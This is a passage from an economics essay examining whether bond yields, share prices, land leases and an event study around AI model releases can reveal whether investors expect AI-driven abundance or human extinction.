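The results on education are less relevant to bonds than those on saving, because a family can inherit cattle or a bank account but not a degree. A student with the Huntington's gene might skip college and put the money into a house for the children, which would not reduce saving. The livestock experiment is therefore better evidence than the larger result on college.

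### Fear of nuclear war

Nuclear war would threaten everyone at once, which makes fear of it a closer comparison with AI extinction. The economist Joel Slemrod studied how this fear affects saving. With Bruce Russett, he used a 1990 survey of 431 Americans to compare how much people saved with how likely they thought nuclear war was. He also compared the US private saving rate over time with opinion polls and with the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close a group of atomic scientists think the world is to catastrophe. A third study, of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, found that countries where people feared war more tended to save less.

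Chow and colleagues give conflicting accounts of research on saving and the perceived risk of nuclear war. In their 2023 post, they wrote that people who saw a higher risk saved less. In their academic draft, they wrote that a higher perceived risk went with more saving, both in the American survey and in the comparison over time. The post is probably right about the survey, because the title of Russett and Slemrod's paper on it links diminished expectations of nuclear war to increased personal savings.

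Even so, the evidence is weak. A comparison of 19 countries may reflect other differences between them, and people who are pessimistic about war may be pessimistic in general or short of money for other reasons. Also, many people would survive a nuclear war, so some of those who feared one had a reason to save more.

### From a person's savings to an economy's interest rate

Savers who care about their children may keep saving after a fatal diagnosis, and lenders can often recover a debt from a dead borrower's estate. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin says that people who expect to be dead next year have no reason to save if they don't want to leave an inheritance. Extinction would leave no heirs, so the same probability of death should reduce saving by more. For this reason, the studies of individuals may understate the effect.

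A larger problem is that some people can save less without changing the interest rate. Carriers of the Huntington's gene are a tiny share of all savers, and if they stop lending, others can replace them at almost the same rate. Chow and colleagues concede that lower saving by individuals need not raise rates across an economy. They treat these studies as evidence that fear of death reduces saving, and rely on theory to link lower saving to higher rates. Expectations of extinction would raise interest rates noticeably only if people who hold a large share of the world's wealth held them and acted on them.

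None of these studies measures the size of the effect on interest rates either. A 30-point fall in college completion cannot be converted into an interest rate. Chow and colleagues found "essentially zero" existing evidence on real rates and existential risks.

### Planning for survival

Some people doubt that people who expect extinction would save less. They argue that a sensible person should plan for survival, because anyone who has spent their savings will be poor if the world survives, and savings will make no difference if it ends.

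The comparison leaves out the pleasure of spending money before the world ends. Someone who takes a long holiday first has still enjoyed it, whereas a card player gets nothing from a lost game. Spending the money on something else, such as a donation to AI safety research, has the same effect on interest rates because the believer has still stopped lending it.

The saving studies count against the strict version of the objection. The Malawian farmers invested more when they learned that survival was more likely, even though their families could have inherited the livestock in any case. If people planned only for the futures in which they survived, this news would not have changed the farmers' plans.

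A weaker version is harder to dismiss. Suppose someone has $100,000 to spend over two years, and everyone might die at the end of the first year. The interest rate is zero, the person is not impatient, and *σ* is 1. Without the risk of death, the best plan is to spend $50,000 a year.

| Chance of extinction | Best spending in the first year | Benefit of adjusting, as extra spending per year | Interest rate that would remove the wish to adjust |
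|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $66,700 | $2,900 | 100% |
| 10% | $52,600 | $70 | 11% |
| 1% | $50,250 | 60 cents | 1% |

Ignoring a 50% risk is an expensive mistake. Adjusting to a 1% risk is worth less than a cup of coffee, even though interest rates should rise by a full percentage point in the model. Adjusting is worth more when the danger lasts for decades, because people have more time over which to move their spending. But a household could sincerely believe in a small yearly risk of extinction and lose very little by leaving its savings alone. The Malawian studies can't show whether people would respond to such a risk, because AIDS was a much larger and more familiar danger to the participants.

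## Why interest rates could stay low even if investors expect transformative AI

Households might ignore a small risk of extinction because they would gain so little by adjusting their savings to it. But rates could also stay low if people take AI seriously and respond by saving more. In the 2023 model, AI either makes everyone rich or kills everyone. Other economists have modeled what happens if AI makes people poorer, enriches only some of them, or gives them new things to buy. In several of these models, investors who expect transformative AI still accept low interest rates.

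### A disaster that leaves survivors

If people fear that AI will cause a depression or a war rather than extinction, they will pay more now for government bonds that would still pay out in such a crisis, because money is especially valuable to them when they are poor. The higher price lowers the bonds' yield. The economists Thomas Rietz and Robert Barro used rare disasters of this kind to explain why shares, which do badly in a crisis, have historically returned so much more than safe bonds.

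A one-year bond that pays $1 illustrates the difference from extinction. Suppose that consumption grows by 2% in a normal year but falls to half of today's level in the disaster, and that people discount the future by 1% because they are impatient. Let *σ* measure how strongly people prefer steady consumption. In the disaster, an extra dollar is worth twice as much as today if *σ* is 1 and eight times as much if *σ* is 3.

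| What people expect next year | Real rate if *σ* = 1 | Real rate if *σ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A normal year for certain | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| 2% chance that consumption halves | 0.9% | −6.8% |
| 2% chance of extinction | 5.1% | 9.4% |
| 2% chance of each | 2.9% | −5.1% |

With *σ* at 1, the normal year adds about 96 cents to the bond's value and the halving of consumption adds 4 cents. Impatience reduces the total by a cent, so the bond is worth 99 cents and yields 0.9%. If there is a 2% chance of extinction instead, the bond is worth only 95 cents, because extinction adds nothing to its value.

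The rates in the right-hand column are unrealistic, but the changes are informative. A 2% chance of extinction raises the interest rate by about two percentage points for either value of *σ*. A 2% chance of the survivable disaster lowers it by two points if *σ* is 1 and by 14 at the other value. So if *σ* is 1, people who fear both catastrophes equally want almost the same interest rate as people who fear neither.

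All this depends on the bond paying out. As Andrews and Farboodi point out, disaster models concern assets that continue to pay when consumption is low. If the government in the example repaid only half its debt after the disaster, the rate with *σ* at 1 would be 3.0%, the same as with no risk of disaster. Investors who expect AI to bankrupt governments therefore have no reason to buy government bonds for safety.

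Investors who expect transformative AI may prefer shares in AI companies. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026; AI-generated, according to its abstract) models investors who buy AI stocks to protect themselves against an AI "singularity" that displaces their consumption. In this model, a high price for AI shares can partly reflect fear, because the shares pay off in a future where their owners lose their livelihoods. Andrews and Farboodi note that the same fear might raise the prices of both bonds and shares.

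### Uncertainty about growth

People don't have to fear a disaster to save as a precaution. It is enough that they are unsure how well off they will be, since losing $10,000 hurts more than gaining $10,000 helps. For moderate uncertainty, economists can add this to the Ramsey rule as an extra term:

*r = ρ + σg − ½σ(σ + 1)s²*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of consumption growth, which measures how far growth could plausibly be from its average. In ordinary times *s* is around 2%, and with *σ* at 1 the extra term lowers the interest rate by only 0.04 percentage points. If AI raised *s* to 20%, the term would lower the rate by four percentage points. Someone who expected 5% annual growth with that much uncertainty would accept a real rate of 2%, compared with the 3% they would want if they expected dependable growth of 2%.

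Uncertainty also lowers the 31% interest rate that Chow and colleagues calculated for growth of 30%. Suppose people think consumption is equally likely to grow by 60% next year or not at all. Average growth is still 30%, but the interest rate falls to 24%. It would fall to about 3% if they thought consumption was equally likely to grow by 90% or shrink by 30%. Uncertainty can therefore keep rates low much more easily when people expect growth of 5% or 10% than when they expect 30%, unless they think they could end up much poorer.

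Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, provide an estimate for the middle of that range. They infer from companies' spending on AI that long-term growth will average about 7% a year, but with substantial risk. If growth rose from 2% to 7%, the Ramsey rule with *σ* at 1 would add five points to the real rate, but in their model the risk-free rate rises by only about half a point. The *equity premium*, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises more, by about three points. To get this result, they allow people to dislike risk more than they dislike uneven consumption over time, whereas the simple Ramsey rule uses *σ* for both.

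The stagnation scenario that Chow and colleagues added to their model is mild. People stay about as rich as they are now, so an extra dollar is worth no more to them than it is today. The scenario doesn't cover a future in which many people lose their jobs and end up poorer.

It is also unclear how many households are making such plans. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more?* describes how expecting to be richer reduces saving, while worrying about jobs or children's prospects increases it. Arellano and McKay, economists interviewed by the bank, doubt that households are behaving like those in the models at all.

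### Gains that go to people who don't hold bonds

AI could make the economy grow quickly while leaving most people no better off. Maresca models this possibility in a 2026 paper in which AI can automate most human labour. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the risk-free rate falls to near zero and the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall slightly on bonds of every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

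Andrews and Farboodi explain that interest rates could stay low because AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds get few of these gains, and their wages may lose value, so they expect to consume less in future even as the economy as a whole booms.

If *ρ* is again 1% and *σ* is 1, a worker who expects to consume 1% less each year would lend at a real rate of about zero. A shareholder who expects to consume 30% more each year would borrow at up to about 31%. If the two could trade freely, the shareholder would borrow from the worker and the rate would settle in between. For it to stay near zero, something has to limit the shareholder's borrowing. For example, lenders may refuse to accept future AI profits as security, or the shareholder may be afraid of going into debt when those profits are so uncertain.

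On inequality, Chow and colleagues replied that the winners' wish to spend early would dominate the market. That holds only if the winners can borrow against gains they have not yet received. If they can't, most of the future wealth has no effect on the bond market today, and the price of safe bonds depends on people who are worried about their jobs. Yields can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whose expectations yields reflect.

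In Maresca's model, the expectation of AI affects financial markets mainly through shares. With an interest rate near zero and an equity premium of over 20%, investors expect shares to return more than 20% a year. Unlike a bond yield, this expected return cannot be read from market prices, because nobody knows what dividends companies will pay.

### A race for wealth before AI arrives

In 2025 the same economist reached the opposite conclusion about interest rates, although this model also has AI taking over people's work. Maresca assumes in the earlier paper that AI replaces all human labour on arrival, and that whoever controls the AI then receives the wages. Each household's share of this "AI labour" depends on how wealthy it is at that moment:

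*household's share relative to the average = (household's wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ*

If *λ* (lambda) is zero, everyone gets the same amount regardless of wealth. If it is 1, a household that is 10% richer than everyone else gets 10% more, and if it is 4, it gets 46% more. When *λ* is above zero, households therefore save to become richer than their neighbours before AI arrives. They all start with the same wealth and save the same amount, so they give up consumption without getting ahead.

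In this model, a rush to save raises interest rates because owning productive capital counts towards a household's share and lending money does not. Someone who buys a bond gives up a chance to increase their share, so they want a high interest rate in compensation. The return on capital falls, however, because households build so much of it.

Maresca sets *σ* to 1 and growth after AI arrives to 30%, and takes the probability of AI arriving each year from either Cotra's forecast or Metaculus. The results for the first year are:

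| Effect of wealth on AI labour | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*λ* = 0) | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Proportional (*λ* = 1) | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Strong (*λ* = 4) | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Most of the increase comes from having any competition at all, and making the competition fiercer adds little. The model also has households saving about 80% of the economy's output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme. Without the competition, they would run down their capital for the first five to 12 years because they expect to be richer later. In reality, many people have little left to save after paying rent, and would stop competing if it required saving 80% of their income.

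Workers lose income to AI in both of Maresca's models, but the results differ because different assets protect them from that loss. If workers want something safe to live on, they buy bonds and yields fall, but if they want a stake in AI, which bonds don't provide, yields rise.

### A savings glut among the rich

Another way for inequality to lower interest rates is for the winners to save most of what they gain. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy in which workers spend their wages and own nothing, while capital owners like being wealthy for its own sake. In the long run, the interest rate in the model is

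*R = ρ ÷ (1 + θW)*

where *W* is the owners' wealth and *θ* (theta) is how much they value wealth for its own sake. If *ρ* is 4%, for example, and *θW* rises from 1 to 3, the rate falls from 2% to 1%. AI increases *W* by doing tasks that workers used to do, so that part of the pay for these tasks goes to the owners of the machines. They don't spend it all, and they accept a lower return on their growing savings.

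In the first version of the paper, Caballero emphasised that "rising capitalist wealth lowers the required return". In the July 2026 revision, the interest rate rises during an AI boom because optimistic investors want to build a lot of capital quickly. The rate is lower only once the economy has settled with a much larger stock of AI capital. If investors lose their optimism too early, building stops and the economy returns to where it started. Caballero describes the figures as illustrative, so they are not estimates of how long the high rates would last or how low rates would be afterwards.

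A 30-year bond bought during the boom could also cover the later period of lower rates, so its yield could rise or fall. Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields fell around AI model releases, and Caballero interprets this as a sign that investors expect those lower rates.

Some historical evidence suggests that saving by the rich affects interest rates. In *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020) used tax records from 1963 to 2019 to trace household saving through the US financial system. They found that saving by the top 1% had surged since the 1980s and had increased demand for safe assets as much as the better-known rise in saving from abroad. Rachel (2025), in *What next for r∗?*, attributes a fall of about five percentage points in the natural rate in advanced economies to changes in the supply of capital and, to a lesser extent, the demand for it. However, these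 changes took decades, and nobody was expecting 30% growth at the time. People who expected to become enormously rich would also want to spend some of the money in advance, and Caballero's rich would resist doing so only if they cared a great deal about wealth itself.

### New things to buy

The Ramsey rule assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. That may be wrong if AI gives them better ways to spend it. Nicholas Decker made a similar argument in Marginal Revolution in January 2025, using the example of television sets, which have become both cheaper and much better. If goods improved greatly but stayed the same price, he argued, a dollar would buy more enjoyment in the future than it does now. People would want to save more, which would push interest rates down, so falling rates could be a sign that AI was coming.

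Better quality alone is not enough to make an extra dollar worth more, because it also makes people better off. Suppose everything a person buys becomes twice as good at the same price. An extra dollar then buys twice as much quality, but if *σ* is 1, the person values each extra unit of quality half as much, so the dollar is worth the same as before. If *σ* is 2, the dollar is worth half as much, and it is worth more only if *σ* is below 1. When a television improves but its price stays the same, statisticians also count that as a fall in prices. This lowers the payments on inflation-linked bonds, so their owners don't get the full benefit of the improvement.

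The argument is stronger for new kinds of goods. Someone who spends $50,000 a year on ten kinds of things spends $5,000 on each. If their income doubles and AI invents ten more kinds that they like as much, they still spend $5,000 on each, and an extra $100 is worth as much to them as before. Andrews and Farboodi cite Scanlon (2019) and Trammell (2024) for models in which the variety of goods keeps growing. If variety grows as fast as spending, growth doesn't affect the real interest rate, which is then just the 1% that people want for their impatience.

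It would be difficult for the variety of goods to keep pace with explosive growth, though. An economy growing at 30% a year becomes almost 14 times as large in a decade. If the number of kinds of goods only doubled in that time, spending on each kind would be about seven times as high, and the real rate would still be above 20%. A few exceptional inventions could matter more than variety in general. For example, a treatment that added 20 healthy years of life would make future money valuable to almost anyone, but only if the treatment was expensive.

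### Borrowing to build AI

Interest rates also depend on how much people want to borrow. Cowen expects AI to raise real rates for several decades because companies will need so much money for chips, data centres and power stations, and AI will make capital more productive. Human-level AI would be like billions of potential workers joining the global economy at about the same time, and he thinks it could plausibly raise investment by 5% of US GDP or more. Ageing societies are also spending their savings. Rates would fall again once AI had created enough new wealth. Cowen calls all this "more a guess than a prediction".

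Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has described a similar sequence. MishTalk's *Fed's Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI* quotes her as saying that strong investment may have raised the neutral rate (also called the natural rate) above its pre-pandemic level. She added that the increase could reverse once the productivity gains arrive, or if well-off people receive a larger share of income.

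In a simple economy, the Ramsey rule already includes this effect. Resources that go into a data centre can't go into consumption, so consumption starts lower and grows faster, and *r* rises with *g*. Investment still helps explain why rates might rise even if ordinary households never think about AI, because it is enough for the companies that borrow to expect high profits. But Andrews and Farboodi point to work by the economist Raj Chetty showing that companies sometimes respond to good but uncertain news by postponing investments they cannot reverse, which reduces borrowing and lowers rates.

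According to Krugman, in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, American officials including Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, Stephen Miran and Kevin Warsh have argued that AI justifies much lower interest rates now because it will raise productivity and reduce inflation. Krugman rejects the conclusion, though he admits that the reasoning "isn't completely nonsensical". Their dispute is about the short-term rates that a central bank sets, so it offers little evidence of the interest rate investors will demand on a 30-year loan.

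### What decides the direction, and why extinction is different

In most of these models, whether expected growth raises or lowers interest rates depends on how much an extra dollar will be worth to bondholders when their bonds pay out. Growth raises rates if bondholders expect to be richer, are fairly sure of it, and expect to run out of good ways to spend the money. It can lower rates if they expect to lose their jobs while others get rich. If borrowing is easy, though, people who expect to gain will push rates up by borrowing, whatever the bondholders fear. The savings glut requires a more unusual assumption, that rich people want to keep accumulating money even when they have little use for it.

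The exceptions for unequal gains and the savings glut, like the one for new goods, do not apply if AI kills everyone. Workers and shareholders would all die, so the division of gains between them would not matter, and Caballero's capital owners could not enjoy their wealth. A risk of extinction would therefore still raise the real rate.

In Maresca's 2025 model, households race to build wealth in order to win AI labour, and this race raises interest rates. The model leaves out extinction, but its equations imply that if extinction replaced a good outcome, there would be no AI labour to win and households would stop racing. At the same overall chance of transformative AI, interest rates in the model would therefore be lower if people expected extinction than if they expected AI to take over their jobs.

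Companies that expected extinction would have little reason to borrow for a power station that takes 20 years to pay for itself. But the companies building AI presumably expect to survive it, and their borrowing could raise rates even if nobody in the bond market believed in extinction.

The greatest difficulty is that few people who fear extinction are certain of it. They may also think AI could cause a war or a collapse in wages that they would survive, perhaps in the years before extinction. In the example with the one-year bond and *σ* at 3, a 2% chance of extinction raises the real rate by about two points, but a chance of less than 0.3% that consumption halves is enough to cancel that increase.

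## Why an interest rate cannot tell extinction from abundance

Suppose real interest rates rose far above their usual range and everyone agreed that AI was the reason. Investors might expect to get enormously rich, or they might expect to die. Both beliefs push rates up, so a low rate is evidence against both, but a high rate could reflect either, which economists call an identification problem.

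It is easiest to see in the Ramsey rule if the risk of extinction has its own term:

*r = ρ + h + σg*

Here *ρ* is impatience alone, and *h* is the *extinction hazard*, the probability per year that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far. Suppose *ρ* is 1%, *σ* is 1 and the 30-year real rate is 6%. That rate is consistent with investors expecting growth of 5% a year and no risk of extinction. It is also consistent with them expecting ordinary growth of 2% and a hazard of 3% a year, which adds up to a 60% chance of extinction within 30 years.

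Surveys of expected growth would help only if economists knew *σ*. Growth of 2% adds between one and ten percentage points to the interest rate if *σ* lies in the range of 0.5 to 5 that Chow and colleagues consider usual.

The 2023 model has the same problem. Its 30-year rate is 5.8% if AI is certain to be aligned and 6.3% if AI is certain to kill everyone. Suppose aligned AI arrives ten years from now and the economy then grows by 30% a year. By the time a 30-year bond bought today matures, 20 years of this growth will have made people about 190 times as rich. With *σ* at 1, a dollar from the bond will be worth 1/190 as much to them as a dollar is today, or about half a cent. After extinction it would be worth nothing, so a buyer today would value the bond almost the same in either case.

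| Years of 30% growth before the bond matures | Consumption, as a multiple of its starting level | Worth of an extra dollar if *σ* = 1 | Worth of an extra dollar if *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 59 cents | 77 cents |
| 5 | 3.7 | 27 cents | 52 cents |
| 10 | 14 | 7 cents | 27 cents |
| 20 | 190 | 0.5 cents | 7 cents |
| Extinction | – | nothing | nothing |

The gap between 5.8% and 6.3% comes mostly from futures in which AI arrives shortly before the bond matures, when people are still not very rich. For the same reason, short bonds separate the two outcomes better than long ones. In the model, a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving at the start of next year would raise the one-year rate from 2.8% to about 5% if the AI were aligned and to about 14% if it were not. But one-year rates mostly reflect central bank policy, which is why Chow and colleagues use long bonds.

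If either the exception about neighbours or the one about new goods held completely, only the expectation of extinction would raise interest rates, so a high rate would be a sign that people expected it.

### How much extinction alone adds to a yield

Suppose investors think there is a probability *P* that humanity will die out before a bond matures in *T* years, and nothing else about their expectations changes. The bond is worth something to them only if they survive, so they will pay 1 − *P* times what they would have paid otherwise. To match the lower price, the yearly yield has to rise by

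*−ln(1 − P) ÷ T*

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is also how lenders price the risk that a borrower will default and repay nothing. Chow and colleagues use a version of the formula to remove default risk from government bond yields, although they assume that lenders get 60% of their money back. After extinction they would get nothing back, and nobody would be there to want it.

| Chance of extinction before the bond matures | Rise in a 10-year yield (percentage points) | Rise in a 30-year yield (percentage points) |
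|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.23 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.93 | 2.31 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 7.68 |

The US 30-year real yield rose by about two points during 2022. Extinction risk could explain the whole rise only if investors had gone from ignoring the possibility to believing there was a 45% chance of extinction within 30 years. If they had come to believe there was a 10% chance, that would have caused about a sixth of the rise, which nobody could have distinguished from the effects of inflation, war and monetary policy. Ten-year yields are more sensitive to extinction risk, but they also fluctuate. In November 2026 they rose a quarter of a point within four trading days, as much as a 2.5% chance of extinction within ten years would raise them.

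The median machine learning researcher in the 2022 survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, and bond yields can't refute that estimate. Even if investors shared it, and treated the whole 10% as the chance of extinction within 30 years, the 30-year yield would be only about a third of a percentage point higher.

If investors believed there was a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, that fear would add almost seven points to the ten-year real yield. The yield was 2.91% in November 2026, so without that fear it would have to be about −4%. Investors as a whole are therefore unlikely to hold this belief, unless they also fear disasters they would survive and are saving for those, or are not adjusting their savings to what they believe.

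### Share prices

In an appendix to their 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call the attempt to read AI forecasts from share prices "simply futile", even though shares seem like a natural way to separate extinction from abundance. A boom might raise share prices sharply, while extinction would make shares worthless.

Their main reason is that AI companies can earn large profits only if AI is aligned, so a high share price doesn't show that investors have ruled out extinction. The price could stay the same if investors came to think that both a boom and extinction were more likely.

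Even a boom might not enrich shareholders. At the time, OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' profits, and a government might nationalise any company that built transformative AI. The company that succeeded might not be publicly traded. A commenter replied that listed companies own parts of private ones, and estimated that Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment in OpenAI could add 60% to Microsoft's value. Another pointed out that this estimate treated several years of income as if it arrived every year. Microsoft's shares rose by about 1% when it announced the deal, no more than they move on an ordinary day.

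The last reason is that faster growth raises interest rates as well as profits, and higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. For shares in the whole economy, whose dividends grow as fast as consumption, the two effects combine into

*price ÷ yearly dividend = 1 ÷ (ρ + h + (σ − 1)g)*

If *σ* is 1, growth has no effect on share prices, because the extra dividends and the higher interest rate cancel out. If *σ* is 2, *ρ* is 1% and there is no extinction hazard, shares cost 33 times their yearly dividend when growth is 2%, but about three times when it is 30%. If *σ* is below 1, faster growth raises share prices.

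Chow and colleagues state this condition backwards in both the appendix and the academic draft. Their own example fits the version given here. They say that an estimate by Best and colleagues (2020), equivalent to a *σ* of 10, implies that share prices would fall sharply on news of faster growth. They also cite the economist John Cochrane, who argues that faster growth lowers share prices in practice.

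Extinction risk lowers share prices whatever *σ* is. If economists were sure that *σ* was below 1, they could take rising yields as a sign of abundance when share prices also rose, and of extinction risk when share prices fell. But if *σ* is above 1, share prices fall in both cases. According to Chow and colleagues, macroeconomists often assume a value above 1 and researchers who study asset prices typically assume one below it, so economists would disagree about how to read the evidence.

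### Land and very long leases

Land would also lose all its value if everyone died, but in a boom it might keep its value better than a bond. AI could make most goods abundant without making any more land in central London. If rents rose as fast as incomes, someone 190 times as rich would collect 190 times as much rent, and with *σ* at 1 that rent would be worth as much to them as their rent is today. A bond would have lost almost all its value. In principle, then, a fall in bond prices alone would point to abundance, and a fall in both bond and land prices would point to extinction.

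Land prices can help tell extinction from abundance only if AI can replace workers but not land, which Chow and colleagues call highly uncertain. If AI made it cheap to build upwards or live far from cities, rents might not keep up with incomes. Even if rents rose faster than incomes, hopes of a boom could push land prices up enough to hide a growing fear of extinction.

Leases also last much longer than any government bond. In some countries, buyers can choose between similar homes with leases of different lengths, some as long as 999 years. If a home with a 999-year lease costs more than a similar one with a 99-year lease, the difference is what buyers will pay today for the years after the shorter lease runs out. People who expected humanity to die out this century would pay almost nothing for those years. Even a 1% risk of extinction each year would leave humanity only a 37% chance of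 surviving the first 99 years, cutting the value of the later ones by nearly two-thirds.

Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2015) used housing contracts of this kind to estimate the yearly rate at which buyers discount future rent, over periods of up to 999 years. Other researchers have done similar work in Singapore and Denmark. Chow and colleagues describe the estimated discount rates as surprisingly low and "certainly less than 10%".

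That only loosely limits what buyers might believe. A discount rate just under 10% could include a 5% annual risk of extinction, which would mean an even chance of extinction within 14 years. The studies Chow and colleagues cite also date from 2015 to 2022, before most home buyers had heard of AI extinction. Home buyers may not be good forecasters either. Someone who thinks a 999-year lease is overpriced can refuse to buy it but can't sell it short (sell a borrowed one now and replace it more cheaply later). Prices can therefore reflect the beliefs of the most optimistic buyers, and Chow and colleagues do not assume that these markets are efficient.

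### Comparing one asset with another

The appendix criticised Matthew Barnett's suggestion of using chipmakers' shares. He replied that investors should look at relative prices. Higher interest rates reduce the value of all shares, so a rise in chipmakers' shares relative to other shares would still show that investors expected more demand for computing. Most large chipmakers are listed companies, and he thought private competitors would find them hard to displace. He noted that Nvidia's shares had gained about 161% in less than a year. Barnett claimed only that interest rates were not obviously a better guide than shares, not that shares were reliable.

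Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also posted the appendix on LessWrong, another discussion site, where one reader made a similar suggestion. The reader argued that fund managers earn money by working out which shares will do better than others, but nobody pays them to tell clients that the world may end and they should spend their savings. Relative share prices might therefore be more accurate than interest rates. Another reader noted that nobody knows what Nvidia would be worth without the prospect of an AI boom, so its market value can't show how much of a boom investors expect.

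Relative prices may well say something about a boom. They can say almost nothing about extinction, for a reason that Andrews and Farboodi set out mathematically. Take two assets that each make a single payment on the same date, and let *q* be the probability that money will be worthless by then. The price of either asset is

*price = (1 − q) × (average value of the payment in all other futures)*

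Dividing one price by the other cancels out 1 − *q*. Suppose two bonds would sell for 90 cents and 80 cents if there were no risk of extinction. If investors come to believe the risk is 20%, the prices fall to 72 cents and 64 cents, but the first bond still costs 1.125 times as much as the second, as it would if the risk were 99%.

Money could also be worthless because everyone already had everything they wanted, which Andrews and Farboodi call a post-scarcity society. This case cancels out of the ratio in the same way. Growth of 30% a year for 20 years would still leave some wants unmet, so it doesn't cancel exactly, particularly if one of the assets is a share in an AI company whose profits have risen enormously.

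The same reasoning explains why extinction risk can't account for the equity premium. As Chow and colleagues point out, extinction would make the return on both shares and bonds −100%, so the risk of it gives investors no reason to prefer one to the other.

In an example in *Hedging the Singularity*, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity". If people survive it, total consumption rises by 50% but the typical household's share halves, leaving that household 25% poorer. Dividends from AI companies more than triple, while those from other companies rise by only 20%. Households therefore pay extra for AI shares as insurance. They would like to insure themselves fully but cannot, because founders and early investors own much of the AI industry and their stakes are not for sale.

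Chen reports these prices, as multiples of the yearly dividend:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

If the chance of a singularity stays the same, a higher risk of extinction makes AI shares less expensive compared with others, because they work as insurance only if investors survive. But the top and bottom rows have the same price ratio. In both, the yearly chance of a singularity that people survive is 0.8%, and the bottom row adds a 0.2% chance of extinction, which lowers both prices slightly. If the premium on AI shares shrank, an observer couldn't tell whether investors had become more afraid of extinction or less afraid of losing their jobs.

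In a preface, Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, lists some mistakes made by the AI agents that wrote the paper. One is describing extinction as consumption falling to zero, when leaving consumption undefined would be cleaner. This matters because in standard models the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, whereas after extinction a dollar is worth nothing. The paper's price formulas do treat extinction correctly, by setting the value of the shares to zero.

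If investors became more afraid of extinction, an ordinary US Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day would fall in price by the same percentage, so the ratio of their prices can't measure the risk of extinction. A change in the ratio must have some other cause, such as fear of inflation, which would mainly hurt the ordinary bond. A steady ratio is less informative, since many changes in expectations would affect both bonds equally. Andrews and Farboodi applied this test to bond prices around the release of new AI models. The ratio moved for longer-dated bonds, so they could rule out changing odds of extinction or post-scarcity as the whole explanation for the price changes.

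## Bond yields around AI model releases

Interest rates have so many causes that their level is a poor guide to what investors think about AI. Changes in rates around important AI news are easier to interpret, because most other causes change little within a few weeks. Economists call this method an *event study*. A single event proves little, since other news can arrive in the same week. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Researchers therefore average the changes over many events and hope that the unrelated news cancels out.

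The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study uses 30 release dates of new AI models, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. More than half of the dates are in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi chose releases from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI because these companies' models most often ranked near the top of a public leaderboard.

For each date, they measured how US government bond yields changed from 15 trading days before the release to 15 trading days after, then repeated this with 30 trading days (about six weeks) on each side. The windows start before the release because some people see a model early. The testing organisation METR, for instance, received GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

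Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and yields stayed lower until the end of the six-week window. Yields on inflation-linked bonds (TIPS) also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

Bond prices rise when yields fall. A drop of ten basis points raises the price of a 20-year zero-coupon bond by about 2%. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, a summary of the 2025 version of the study, mistakenly reports that bond prices fell.

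Chow and colleagues argue that news that brings transformative AI closer should raise yields, whether investors expect abundance or extinction. Andrews told MIT Sloan that he found the decline in yields around model releases "very, very surprising".

### Testing whether the falls were luck

Thirty events is a small sample, and news about the central bank can move yields by more than ten basis points in a week. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used two tests that work with little data.

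The *permutation test* replaces the real release dates with 30 trading days picked at random, keeping the same number in each calendar year, and measures how yields moved around them. It repeats this 5,000 times. If yields fell further around the real dates than around nearly all the sets of random ones, luck is a poor explanation for the fall. The test assumes that, within a year, companies were as likely to release a model on one trading day as on any other.

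That assumption may be wrong, because companies can react to each other's releases. The *time-shift test* keeps the real release dates, including any bunching, and shifts the yield history by up to 199 trading days in either direction. If yields fall unusually far around the release dates only without the shift, luck is again a poor explanation. This test assumes instead that daily changes in yields followed the same pattern throughout the period. It also needs many months of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi left out the eight dates after 7 July 2025.

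Each test produces a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the real one if releases had nothing to do with yields. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. For the ten-year Treasury yield and the 15-day window, the p-value was below 0.01 in the permutation test and 0.04 in the time-shift test.

But Andrews and Farboodi tested 12 yields, seven on ordinary Treasury bonds and five on TIPS, and one of 12 could easily look significant by chance. To correct for this, they compared the most extreme change among the 12 real yields with the most extreme change among the 12 in each fake or shifted history. The corrected p-values were:

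| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that shortened AI timelines | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
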